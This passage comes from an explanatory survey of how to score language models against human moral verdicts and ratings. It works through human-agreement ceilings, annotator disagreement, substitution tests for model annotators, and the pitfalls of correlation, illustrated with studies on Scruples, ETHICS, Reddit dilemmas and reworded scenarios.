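For the everyday dilemmas, the best-fitting symmetrical distribution is almost flat, as in the middle row of the table, with α close to 1 for each option. If three annotators all chose the same option, step 3 gives Dirichlet(4, 1), which implies a 94% chance that most people would choose it too. If they split two to one, step 3 gives Dirichlet(3, 2), which implies a 69% chance that most people would agree with the two. With 49 unanimous dilemmas and 51 split ones, the oracle would match the majority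 of three on about 81% of the dilemmas and a single annotator on about 75%.

The estimate of 75% relies on the assumption of a Dirichlet distribution, because the verdicts themselves are compatible with anything from 66% to 78%. Lourie and colleagues checked how much such problems matter by simulating data for which they knew the oracle's true score. These are the estimator's errors as a percentage of that score:

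| Simulated data | Accuracy | F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling the Scruples anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three annotators per case | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| True shares from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Errors this small are reassuring, but the simulations tested having few annotators and assuming the wrong distribution separately. The two problems are most dangerous together, because a few verdicts per case aren't enough to show that the assumed distribution is wrong.

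Cross-entropy, in the last column, is a penalty for assigning low probability to verdicts that people gave. On one case it equals −Σ yⱼ log pⱼ, where yⱼ is the share of annotators who gave verdict *j* and pⱼ is the probability the model assigned to it. Lower is better, so the "ceiling" is the lowest penalty the oracle can expect, which is above zero whenever people disagree. On the cancelled move, the oracle's penalty is 0.673, and that of a model that assigns 50% to each verdict is 0.693. (A distance between distributions has a similar minimum, the sampling floor, when annotators are few.)

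### The gap in 2020

Scruples has two parts. Besides the Reddit anecdotes, it contains 10,000 pairs of short actions, such as "not escorting my sister home" and "getting upset with customer service". Crowd workers said which action in each pair was less ethical. Lourie and colleagues trained several models of the time on both parts, and the one with the lowest cross-entropy was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT:

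| | RoBERTa version | People | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes, F1 (higher is better) | 0.302 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Anecdotes, cross-entropy (lower is better) | 1.030 | not measured | 0.742 |
| Action pairs, F1 | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |
| Action pairs, cross-entropy | 0.566 | not measured | 0.498 |

On the action pairs, the model scored almost as well as people, but the estimated ceiling was about four points above people and six above the model. On the anecdotes, people scored 22 points below the ceiling, and Lourie and colleagues call human performance on such ambiguous tasks "misleadingly low" as a target. They have no cross-entropy for people because it is hard to get a person to state a full probability distribution.

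Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models struggled with long, complicated stories more than with basic moral judgments, which would explain why they did much better on short descriptions of actions. The gap was measured on models from 2020, before chatbots, so it is little guide to how close current models come to the ceiling.

### Noise ceilings for ratings

Researchers who use ratings often measure the correlation between a model's ratings and a person's across many cases. People's ratings vary for reasons no model could predict, so even the best possible model would have an average correlation below 1. Researchers call that model's average correlation the noise ceiling, and they usually report a lower and an upper estimate of it.

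*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains both estimates. In one experiment, 30 people rated how likely each of 820 images was to contain each digit from 0 to 9. To get the lower estimate, the researchers correlated each person's ratings with the average ratings of the other 29, then took the mean of those correlations. The average of 29 people still contains some of their chance errors, so a perfect model should do at least as well.

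The upper estimate is the highest average correlation that any single set of predictions could achieve with these 30 people. If no ratings are missing, researchers can find those predictions by putting each person's ratings on a common scale and averaging them. The average includes each person's own ratings, so it fits some of their chance errors, which a model couldn't anticipate. The estimate is therefore too high if everyone's ratings consist of a shared response plus independent errors.

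The same calculation works for moral ratings. Suppose that people rate many actions from "very wrong" to "very virtuous", and that half the variation in each person's ratings is a shared response to the actions while half is that person's own random error. The expected correlations are:

| | 5 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower estimate (leave one out) | 0.63 | 0.70 |
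| True ceiling | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Upper estimate | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The correlation between two people is again well below the ceiling, just as 68% was below 80% in the worked example. The two estimates differ by 14 points with five people but are almost equal with thirty.

The ceiling is also higher if the reference is the group's average rating, because individual errors partly cancel. The ceiling is then √(S / (S + E/n)), where S is the variance of the shared response, E is the variance of one person's errors and n is the number of people. In the example, it would be 0.91 for an average of five people and 0.98 for an average of thirty. A model would look better than it is if a researcher measured its correlation with the group average but used the ceiling for individuals.

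### When the lower estimate stays too low

Neuroscientists use noise ceilings to judge how well models predict brain activity. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for four common estimators and checks them against simulations. It finds that the estimators can fall below the true ceiling when people respond in consistently different ways. The leave-one-out estimate stays too low no matter how many people take part. The common variant that keeps each person in the average, which many would expect to give an upper limit, also fell below the true ceiling in simulations with about eight or more people.

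Suppose half of a group rates actions by the harm they do, and the other half by whether they break a promise. Suppose also that the two patterns of ratings are unrelated, and that each person always rates the same action the same way. Each person's ratings would then correlate at about 0.71 with the average of a large group. But a model fitted to each person separately could reach a correlation of 1.0 with that person's ratings, because they are perfectly predictable.

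Whether 0.71 is too low a ceiling depends on what the model has to predict. Models of brain activity make a separate prediction for each person, and Maier and colleagues note that methods making one prediction for everyone avoid this bias. In the example, a chatbot that gives everyone the same rating can't do better than 0.71 on average. The ceiling would be too low for a model that knows an annotator's earlier verdicts.

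On the hard kidney pair, an oracle given only the share of participants who chose each option would match 53% of the choices, while a predictor given each participant's usual choice would match about 86%.

With real recordings, nobody knows the true ceiling, so Maier and colleagues could not measure how far off published estimates are. They recommend reporting a range when researchers have only a lower estimate. Suppose a model correlates at 0.60 with individual raters and the lower estimate is 0.63, as it is for five people in the table. The model then achieves between 60% (0.60 / 1) and 95% (0.60 / 0.63) of what is possible. The true figure in this example is 85%.

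### What the estimates assume

These estimates assume that annotators judge independently. Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole can read earlier comments before they vote, although the response form comes first on the page. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post to limit the influence of other votes. If the public split 60 to 40 on every anecdote and every commenter copied the first one, each anecdote would get a unanimous vote and the estimated ceiling would be close to 100%. But a predictor that knew the public's true shares would match the votes only 60% of the time. Maier and colleagues describe the same problem in brain recordings, where errors shared between recordings look like a real response and raise every estimate.

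BEST also assumes that the number of verdicts on a case is unrelated to how they split. That is doubtful on a forum, where a divisive story may attract more comments. The anecdotes with the most votes would then be unusually contested. Because those anecdotes also provide the most information about α, the estimator would probably make anecdotes with fewer votes look more contested than they are, which would make the ceiling too low.

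The annotators should also come from the population that the model is supposed to predict. Resnick and colleagues cite research in which algorithms scored well against the labels of online crowd workers but worse against those of other groups. A ceiling estimated from one group can be too high for another whose members disagree more with each other. Pooling groups can make the ceiling too low for a predictor that knows each annotator's group. If everyone in one group calls an act acceptable and everyone in an equally large group calls it wrong, the oracle matches half of the annotators, while such a predictor would match all of them.

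Few datasets use new annotators for every case. When the same three people judge every case, their personal habits affect verdicts throughout the dataset, but BEST treats each verdict as if it came from a random member of the public. A model trained on these verdicts could learn the three annotators' habits and score above the estimated ceiling without getting better at predicting anyone else's judgments.

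The ceiling, like human agreement, depends on which cases a dataset includes, so a ceiling estimated from clear-cut cases is too high for disputed ones. The ceiling for ETHICS is close to 100%.

The ceiling is an expected score, so a model can exceed it by luck on a small test. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that when labels are 60% certain, a score on 100 cases will fall between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time. A score of 66% on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has beaten the 60% ceiling. Scoring the oracle and the model against the same recorded verdicts, as BEST does, removes some of this luck because an unusually easy or hard set of verdicts affects both scores.

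## Scoring a model against yes-or-no verdicts

The most common score for a model is the share of cases on which it gives the same verdict as most annotators. A case that split annotators 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous one, so the size of the minority doesn't affect the score.

### Agreement with the majority

Machidon and colleagues used this score on their 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. They chose short, clear cases that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on facts or wording. The table gives the percentage of cases on which three frontier models matched the majority of three annotators:

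| Question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChatGPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this act wrong? | 91.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Is this a reasonable excuse? | 93.9 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| Is this a reasonable expectation? | 82.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| Which outcome is better? | 91.9 | 87.9 | 91.9 |
| Does this person show this trait? | 86.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| All cases | 88.9 | 88.7 | 88.3 |

The overall scores don't show which model is best, because the difference between first and last is about three cases. Four smaller open models scored between 78.5% and 85.9%.

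Claude matched the majority verdict of three annotators at a rate of 0.889, while two annotators matched each other at 0.881. A majority is usually easier to match than a single person, so the difference doesn't show that Claude agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

With three annotators per case, pairwise agreement of 0.881 implies that about 82% of the cases were unanimous and 18% were split two to one. On average, each annotator sided with the majority on about 94% of cases, but this figure overstates human performance because the annotator's own vote helped to form the majority. A fairer comparison is with a fourth person from the same population, who would match the majority on between 88% and 93% of cases, depending on how evenly that population divides on the contested ones. Claude therefore did as well as such a person would, or up to about four points worse.

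The chance-corrected figures are even more misleading. Machidon and colleagues report kappas of 0.849 to 0.857 between the frontier models and the majority, but only 0.755 among the annotators. Working backwards from the raw agreement gives a chance agreement of about 22% in the first calculation and 51% in the second. If chance agreement were 51% in both, Claude's kappa would be about 0.77. The first calculation may have pooled the labels from all five kinds of case, which would make accidental matches look rarer than they are.

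Averaged over pairs, the frontier models agreed with one another at 0.912 and the annotators at 0.881, so the models' verdicts were somewhat more alike than the people's. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the majority. Any two of these models differed on about 9% of cases and each missed the majority on about 11%, so both must have missed on about 7%. About six in ten of one model's misses were therefore also misses for any given other model, and a vote among the three would not remove many of them.

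### Lower agreement on forum dilemmas

Models did much worse in an earlier test on Reddit posts. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The five possible verdicts were that the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. The human reference was the verdict in the highest-scoring comment, which the forum treats as official.

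GPT-4 agreed best with the forum, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34. The models also disagreed with each other:

| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the forum | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 Bison | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B or Llama 2 7B and any other model | below 0 |
| GPT-4, asked twice | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku, asked three times | 0.89 |

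GPT-4 and Claude Haiku were far more consistent with themselves than with other models, so most of their disagreement came from different leanings rather than random variation. Some models had extreme leanings, such as Llama 2, which blamed the poster on 79% of posts, while the forum did so on 17%.

These results also show how raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is very common. The forum's verdict was "not at fault" on 76.4% of posts, so a program that always gave that answer would agree with the forum 76.4% of the time. GPT-4's alpha of 0.34 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 73%. Raw agreement would therefore rank the program above GPT-4, while alpha would rank it below, at about −0.1.

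Several differences could explain the contrast with the ETHICS cases. The forum posts are longer and more contested, and the models are older and had to choose among five verdicts instead of two. The reference verdict also came from a single top-voted comment, which may not match what most commenters thought. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters.

### Which cases a model misses

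Two models can match the majority equally often and still differ a great deal. Suppose people are unanimous on 60 of 100 cases and split 60 to 40 on the others, and two imaginary models each miss the majority verdict on ten cases:

| | Misses ten unanimous cases | Misses ten contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 90% | 90% |
| On unanimous cases | 83% | 100% |
| On contested cases | 100% | 75% |
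| Average agreement with one person | 74% | 82% |

The first model gives ten verdicts that nobody shares, while 40% of people agree with each of the second model's misses. Reporting accuracy separately for each consensus level reveals this difference by showing whether a model goes wrong where people agree or where they are divided.

Machidon and colleagues don't break their scores down this way, but one of their examples is a miss of the first kind. A seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer "because I sold him a nice truck". All three annotators found this expectation reasonable, but none of the three frontier models did.

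Sachdeva and van Nuenen come closer to an analysis by consensus level. They counted how many of the seven models chose each verdict on a post and compared that with the share of commenters who gave it. When more models chose "at fault", a larger share of commenters tended to choose it too, with the steepest rise between three and five models. The same was true of "not at fault". Disagreement among the models was therefore a rough guide to disagreement among people, even though several models were poor predictors individually. These results are averages over many posts, so they don't show how often any one model contradicted a near-unanimous forum.

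Accuracy by consensus level is unreliable when there are few verdicts per case, because a small panel can be unanimous on a case that divides the public, and its majority can differ from the public's. On the cancelled move, a panel of three will have a majority for "wrong" 35% of the time. Even a perfect predictor of public opinion would score poorly on the contested cases, because the recorded majority depends partly on who is on the panel.

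### Scoring against every annotator

Researchers can avoid choosing a majority verdict by comparing the model with each annotator separately and averaging the results. The average shows what share of people would agree with the model's verdict, which is more practical to know than whether the verdict matches the majority's.

Unlike agreement with the majority, this score can be compared directly with how often pairs of annotators agree. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ETHICS cases, the score could be anywhere from about 83%, if all the misses were on unanimous cases, to 90%, if all were on split ones. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time, so the published figures don't show whether Claude agreed with individual annotators more or less often than they agreed with each other.

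Scoring against every annotator counts a slip as a real disagreement, so the model loses credit for giving the verdict that the person meant to give. Readers should compare the score with the ceiling for those cases, not with 100%.

### Removing people's inconsistency

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, try to separate slips and wavering from steady disagreement. They score a model against each annotator's primary label, the verdict that person would give most often if asked the same question many times. In the case of two possible verdicts, the method works like this:

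1. Find cases that the same annotators judged twice, group them by how contested they are, and calculate *r*, the share of repeated judgments that changed.
2. Use *r* to estimate *f*, the probability that a recorded verdict differs from the annotator's usual one. A judgment changes if exactly one of the two answers is unusual, so *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.
3. Correct the recorded shares on each case: corrected share = (recorded share − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*). Treat any negative result as zero.
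4. Draw new verdicts from the corrected shares, preferably at least ten per case, and score the model against all of them.

Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a large collection of online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, 29.1% of repeated judgments changed, so *f* is about 0.18. Correcting for this, a recorded 60–40 split becomes about 65–35.

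The correction always increases the majority's share, but it has little effect when people are almost evenly divided. On the hard kidney pair, participants departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time. Correcting for that changes the split from 52.9–47.1 to about 54–46, so people's usual choices would still divide almost evenly.

The scores on the toxicity data fell sharply. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Recall is the share of comments with a "toxic" verdict that the model also labels toxic.

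| | Against the majority | Against people's usual verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Perfect predictor of the majority, ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.734 |
| Trained model, recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |
| Perfect predictor of the majority, recall | 1.0 | 0.494 |

Most of the drop comes from disagreement among the annotators, since even a perfect predictor of the majority falls to 0.734. Scores fell less on tasks where annotators agreed more. On photographs of things like cars and cats, a perfect predictor of the majority matched 91.1% of the labels people were estimated to usually give.

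The perfect predictor's accuracy is the highest that any model could reach. The same is not true of its scores on the measures in the table, although Gordon and colleagues describe them as the highest possible. The trained model has slightly higher recall than the perfect predictor, which is possible because a model can raise its recall by labeling more comments toxic. The perfect predictor also outputs only "toxic" or "not toxic", and a predictor that ranked comments by how many people found them toxic would probably have a higher ROC AUC. The scores of 0.726 and 0.734 therefore don't show that the trained model had almost no room to improve.

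The correction also appears to remove only part of the error. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 2,662 instances in which one annotator had judged the same comment at least three times, so the annotator's usual verdict was reasonably clear. Using one judgment per instance, the method brought accuracy 27% closer to the score based on those usual verdicts, and ROC AUC 36% closer.

Many datasets contain no repeated judgments. For these, Gordon and colleagues predict each annotator's verdicts from those of similar annotators and treat the prediction errors as inconsistency. On the toxicity data, this raised the average *f* from 0.12 to 0.16 and the perfect predictor's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. The method is risky for moral verdicts because it can count an unusual but firmly held view as inconsistency.

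It may also be wrong to assign a single usual verdict to people who waver. Someone who finds the cancelled move nearly balanced might accept either answer from a model, but the method gives the model no credit for the answer that this person gives 40% of the time.

Gordon and colleagues did not test a set of moral verdicts, so their results don't show how much a moral score would fall.

### The model as one more annotator

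Another approach is to ask whether a model could take a person's place on a panel. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each case that this person judged, calculate what share of the remaining annotators match the model, and what share match the person.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
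4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, ε. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because models are cheaper and experts are the most expensive to replace.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the model succeeds, and the model passes if it is at least 0.5.

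Suppose two of the three remaining annotators judge the cancelled move "acceptable" and one judges it "wrong". A model verdict of "acceptable" matches two of them, while a verdict of "wrong" from the left-out annotator matches one, so the model scores higher on that case.

The allowance can decide the result. If the model and the person tie on 80 of 100 cases, and the model is closer to the others on 8 and the person on 12, then the model's figure is 0.88 and the person's is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2, the model clearly succeeds against this person, but with an allowance of 0.1, it needs more than 100 cases to do so. Since the person is closer to the rest of the panel overall, passing means that the model is an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, not that it is as good as a person.

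Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed, though sometimes only with a particular style of prompt. The tasks included rating summaries and assessing skin lesions, but none asked for moral verdicts.

The test also favours models that ignore minority verdicts. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "acceptable" and "wrong", a model does best by giving the majority verdict on every case. A model can even pass by giving every case the same label, if that label is common enough. In one of their tasks, 89% of the majority ratings were the top score, and a model that always gave that score would have passed. They suggest giving more weight to cases with rarer labels. They also warn that models can pass too easily when annotators are careless, so researchers should report how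 well the annotators agree.

### A newer test on moral verdicts

The original test needs annotators who have each judged many cases, which forum voters rarely have. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of cases and three human verdicts for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's. The model passes if one can be statistically confident that the replacement increases disagreement, measured as one minus Krippendorff's alpha, by less than 10%.

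Their 20 datasets include Scruples. On a sample of 300 items from it, alpha among people was 0.38. Replacing one person with a model gave these results:

| Replacement | Alpha of the mixed panel |
|---|---|
| None (three people) | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 |
| Six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 0.08 to 0.27 |

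The Gemini models made the panels more consistent, which means they agreed with people more than another person did. Only two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, so the rise in panel consistency understates the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people must have been nearly 0.5, compared with 0.38 between two people. This is evidence that the model predicts people's verdicts well, not that its moral judgment is better. The Scruples data has also been public for years, so some of these models may have been trained on it.

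Higher agreement can mean losing minority views. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. Omar and colleagues propose that researchers who want to preserve variety run the test separately within each group, or use a stricter version that also fails a model for raising agreement too much. On Scruples, a 10% change in disagreement corresponds to a change in alpha of about 0.06. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha by 0.07, so it would probably fail the stricter version.

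The test is also uninformative when people barely agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

### Ranking models among annotators

Skorski and Landowska also treated the model as an annotator, but they ranked it against people instead of testing whether it could replace one. They added one of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick) to the human annotators of the tweets, news passages and Reddit comments, then applied their method for estimating true labels and annotators' errors. They ranked all the annotators by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of texts with a moral concern that the annotator marked and the share of texts without it that the annotator left unmarked.

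The models typically ranked in the top quarter. These are the ranges of their percentile ranks, where 100 is the best:

| | Tweets | News passages | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate moral concerns | 63–100 | 75–98 | 43–100 |
| Any moral content | 42–54 | not meaningful | 14–57 |

The models did much worse at recognising whether a tweet or Reddit comment had any moral content. DeepSeek and Llama both finished at the 14th percentile on the Reddit comments. Only six humans annotated those comments, so the 14th percentile means last out of seven.

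The high ranks for separate concerns partly reflect the choice of measure. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for people, but they also more often marked a concern that wasn't there (16.1% compared with 10.1%). Balanced accuracy gives rare and common labels equal weight, which favours annotators who mark rare concerns freely. Suppose 2% of Reddit comments express a concern with purity. At the error rates that Skorski and Landowska estimate, Claude would make about 95 mistakes per 1,000 comments and the average annotator about 47. But Claude would miss one or two of the 20 comments about purity, while the average annotator would miss 11, so Claude would get the higher balanced accuracy (91% compared with 70%) and rank first.

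The ranking also depends on the method's assumption that each text has one true label, so annotators with a stricter standard for moral language rank lower.

Even a fair ranking on this task would not show how well models predict moral verdicts. Claude labeled a comment about whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" as expressing concerns about care, fairness and authority. Someone could agree with all three labels and still think removing the dictator would be wrong.

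## Scoring a model against moral ratings

People who agree that an act is wrong can still differ over how wrong it is, and ratings capture this. Researchers usually average people's ratings of each case, then compare the model's ratings with those averages. If *mᵢ* is the model's rating of case *i*, *hᵢ* is the human average and there are *n* cases, the usual scores are:

- Correlation, r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²), where m̄ and h̄ are the averages over all cases. It is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 if there is no such relationship.
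- Average absolute error, Σ|mᵢ − hᵢ| / n, which is how far the model's ratings are from the human averages, ignoring direction.
- Bias, Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ) / n, which is positive if the model's ratings are too favourable on the whole and negative if they are too harsh.

These can disagree about which model is best. Here are four invented cases and three imaginary models, on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good):

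| | People's average | Lenient model | Exaggerating model | Two-rating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend about being ill | −2 | −1 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Cancelling on a friend who is moving house | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Lending a neighbour a ladder | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Average absolute error | | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
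| Bias | | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models' ratings correlate perfectly with people's but are wrong in every case, because correlation stays the same when every rating is shifted by the same amount or stretched by the same factor. The two-rating model only separates good acts from bad ones, yet it has the smallest error and a correlation of 0.95.

Bias can also be misleading. The exaggerating model has zero bias because it rates bad acts too harshly by exactly as much as it rates good acts too generously. Calculating bias separately for good and bad acts would reveal both errors.

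### The dispute over a correlation of 0.95

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The result drew attention because it suggested that language models might replace some human participants in psychology experiments.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study, led by Matthew Grizzard. The researchers compared predictions from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, with average ratings from 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions again correlated highly with the human averages, but differed clearly from them on 52 situations. The models tended to rate moral and neutral actions as better than people did, and immoral actions as worse, much like the exaggerating model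 in the table.

The models also used few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine different values and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57. Part of this difference is expected, because averages over many people are rarely exactly equal, and a single person choosing whole numbers would also repeat values often. But the repetition loses information, because the models gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently.

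The count of 52 shows that the models' errors were widespread, but not how large they were. Averages from hundreds of people are precise enough that even a modest difference can be clear. Both models are also old, with text-davinci-003 dating from 2022 and GPT-4o from 2024.

Some newer evidence suggests a similar tendency in choices. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) reports that leading models deciding which patient should receive a kidney showed little of the indecision that people express. This isn't the same as giving extreme ratings, but in both cases the models' answers are more decisive than people's.

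### Rewording the scenarios

A model could also achieve a high correlation by recognising familiar phrases. In 2025, other researchers tested this by changing a word or two in each of 30 scenarios to greatly alter its meaning. They randomly assigned people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and kept 374 participants after attention checks. They gave the models the same instructions, including a warning that odd wording was not a mistake, and added some examples of rated scenarios. Each model rated each scenario ten times.

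On the original wording, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's. But across 23 of the scenarios, its average absolute error was about 0.8 points, and its rating was more extreme than the human average on 22. The human averages were mostly close to 3 or −3, so a program that rated every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would also have had a correlation of 0.99 on those 23 scenarios, with an average error of only 0.3. On a set like this, a correlation of 0.99 shows little more than that the model can tell good acts from bad ones.

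The rewording made the difference between people and models much more obvious:

| Original scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully convicted" | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner | "its key" | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "rats" | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
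| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection | "into a busy intersection" | 3.3 → 1.8 | 3.8 → 3.6 |

People's average ratings moved by 2.2 points per scenario, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.4. The other models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model that researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. All the correlations below are with people's average ratings:

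| | Average change in rating | Original scenarios | Reworded scenarios | Model's original ratings against people's reworded ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The last column shows how well each model would have done if it had ignored the new words and repeated its earlier ratings. GPT-4o-mini's correlation would have been almost the same, and GPT-3.5's would have been slightly higher. Llama and Centaur gained a little from the new words. So the remaining correlation was mostly because people's ratings of the two versions were still correlated (0.54).

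These figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 scenarios. Llama's 0.64 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.81. But for all four models, the drop from the original scenarios is far too large to be due to chance.

Some participants may have missed the changes too. The participants' average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection was still 1.8, which is hard to explain if everyone noticed the word. Several of the new scenarios were also bizarre, such as offering to help an elderly neighbour paint his dog, and people rarely need moral judgments about those. The sentences about the prisoners and the briefcase are better evidence because they are ordinary.

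None of the four was a leading model even in 2025, and current ones may be much better at detecting a word like "rightfully". The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a 2026 model's performance would drop. They do show that a model can reach a correlation of 0.99 on one set of scenarios and still judge slightly different ones very poorly.

### When a high correlation is useful

Correlation is still a useful measure when the model only needs to put cases in roughly the right order. For example, a psychologist who has written 200 short stories and needs some about mild wrongs and some about serious ones for an experiment can have a model sort them first, then check the chosen ones with people. If the model's ratings are all a point too high, the order is unaffected.

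Shifting and stretching are also easy to fix. A researcher can collect human ratings for a small share of the cases, fit a straight line that converts the model's ratings into human ones, and apply it to the rest. For the lenient model in the first table, the line subtracts 1 from each rating, and for the exaggerating model it divides each rating by 2. Both models would then match the human ratings on all four cases. No such line can fix the two-rating model, because that model gives the same rating to acts that people rate differently.

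The correlation r can also be used to calculate how much error would remain after the best linear correction of the model's ratings. The typical remaining error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the human averages. This can be larger than a high correlation seems to imply, since it is 14% of the standard deviation at a correlation of 0.99 and 31% at 0.95.

Correlation also depends on which cases researchers choose. If the typical remaining error is one point and the human averages have a standard deviation of three points, because the set ranges from murder to rescue, the correlation is 0.94. If the set contains only everyday wrongs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the same error gives a correlation of 0.55. A model can therefore have a much higher correlation on a varied set than on a narrow one, even if it is equally accurate on both.

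Rewording is a more serious problem for this defence, because a line fitted to ordinary scenarios can't correct a model that misses what is new about an unusual scenario. A psychologist testing how people respond to small changes in a story would be relying on the model for the kind of task GPT-4o-mini failed. Correlation is a reasonable score for sorting familiar kinds of cases if the researcher has checked some of them against people, but it is weak evidence that a model could replace those people.

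### Predicting everyday norms

A model's error on a rating scale is easier to interpret when compared with the errors of individual people. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used 555 everyday behaviours, pairing each of 37 actions, such as laughing, cursing or reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus or a church. Most of these behaviours concern manners rather than morals, so the results are only an indirect guide to how well models predict moral ratings.

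The human ratings came from 555 people in the United States. Each rated 50 of the behaviours from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per behaviour. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating that Americans would give, using up to two decimals. They asked five times per behaviour and averaged the answers. Because people could only give whole numbers, they also scored the models after rounding their estimates:

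| | Average error | Average error, rounded | Participants with a larger error | Participants with a larger error, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5 came closer to the group average than every participant did, or than all but two after rounding. Participants rated different behaviours, and some behaviours are harder to predict than others. But the results were almost the same when the researchers compared each person with the models on only the behaviours that person had rated.

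Rounding raised GPT-4.5's error by only 0.07 points, which suggests that a model can use few distinct values without adding much error if those values are spread across the scale. Many of Claude Sonnet 4's answers clustered at values such as 3.25, 6.75 and 7.85, even when it could use decimals.

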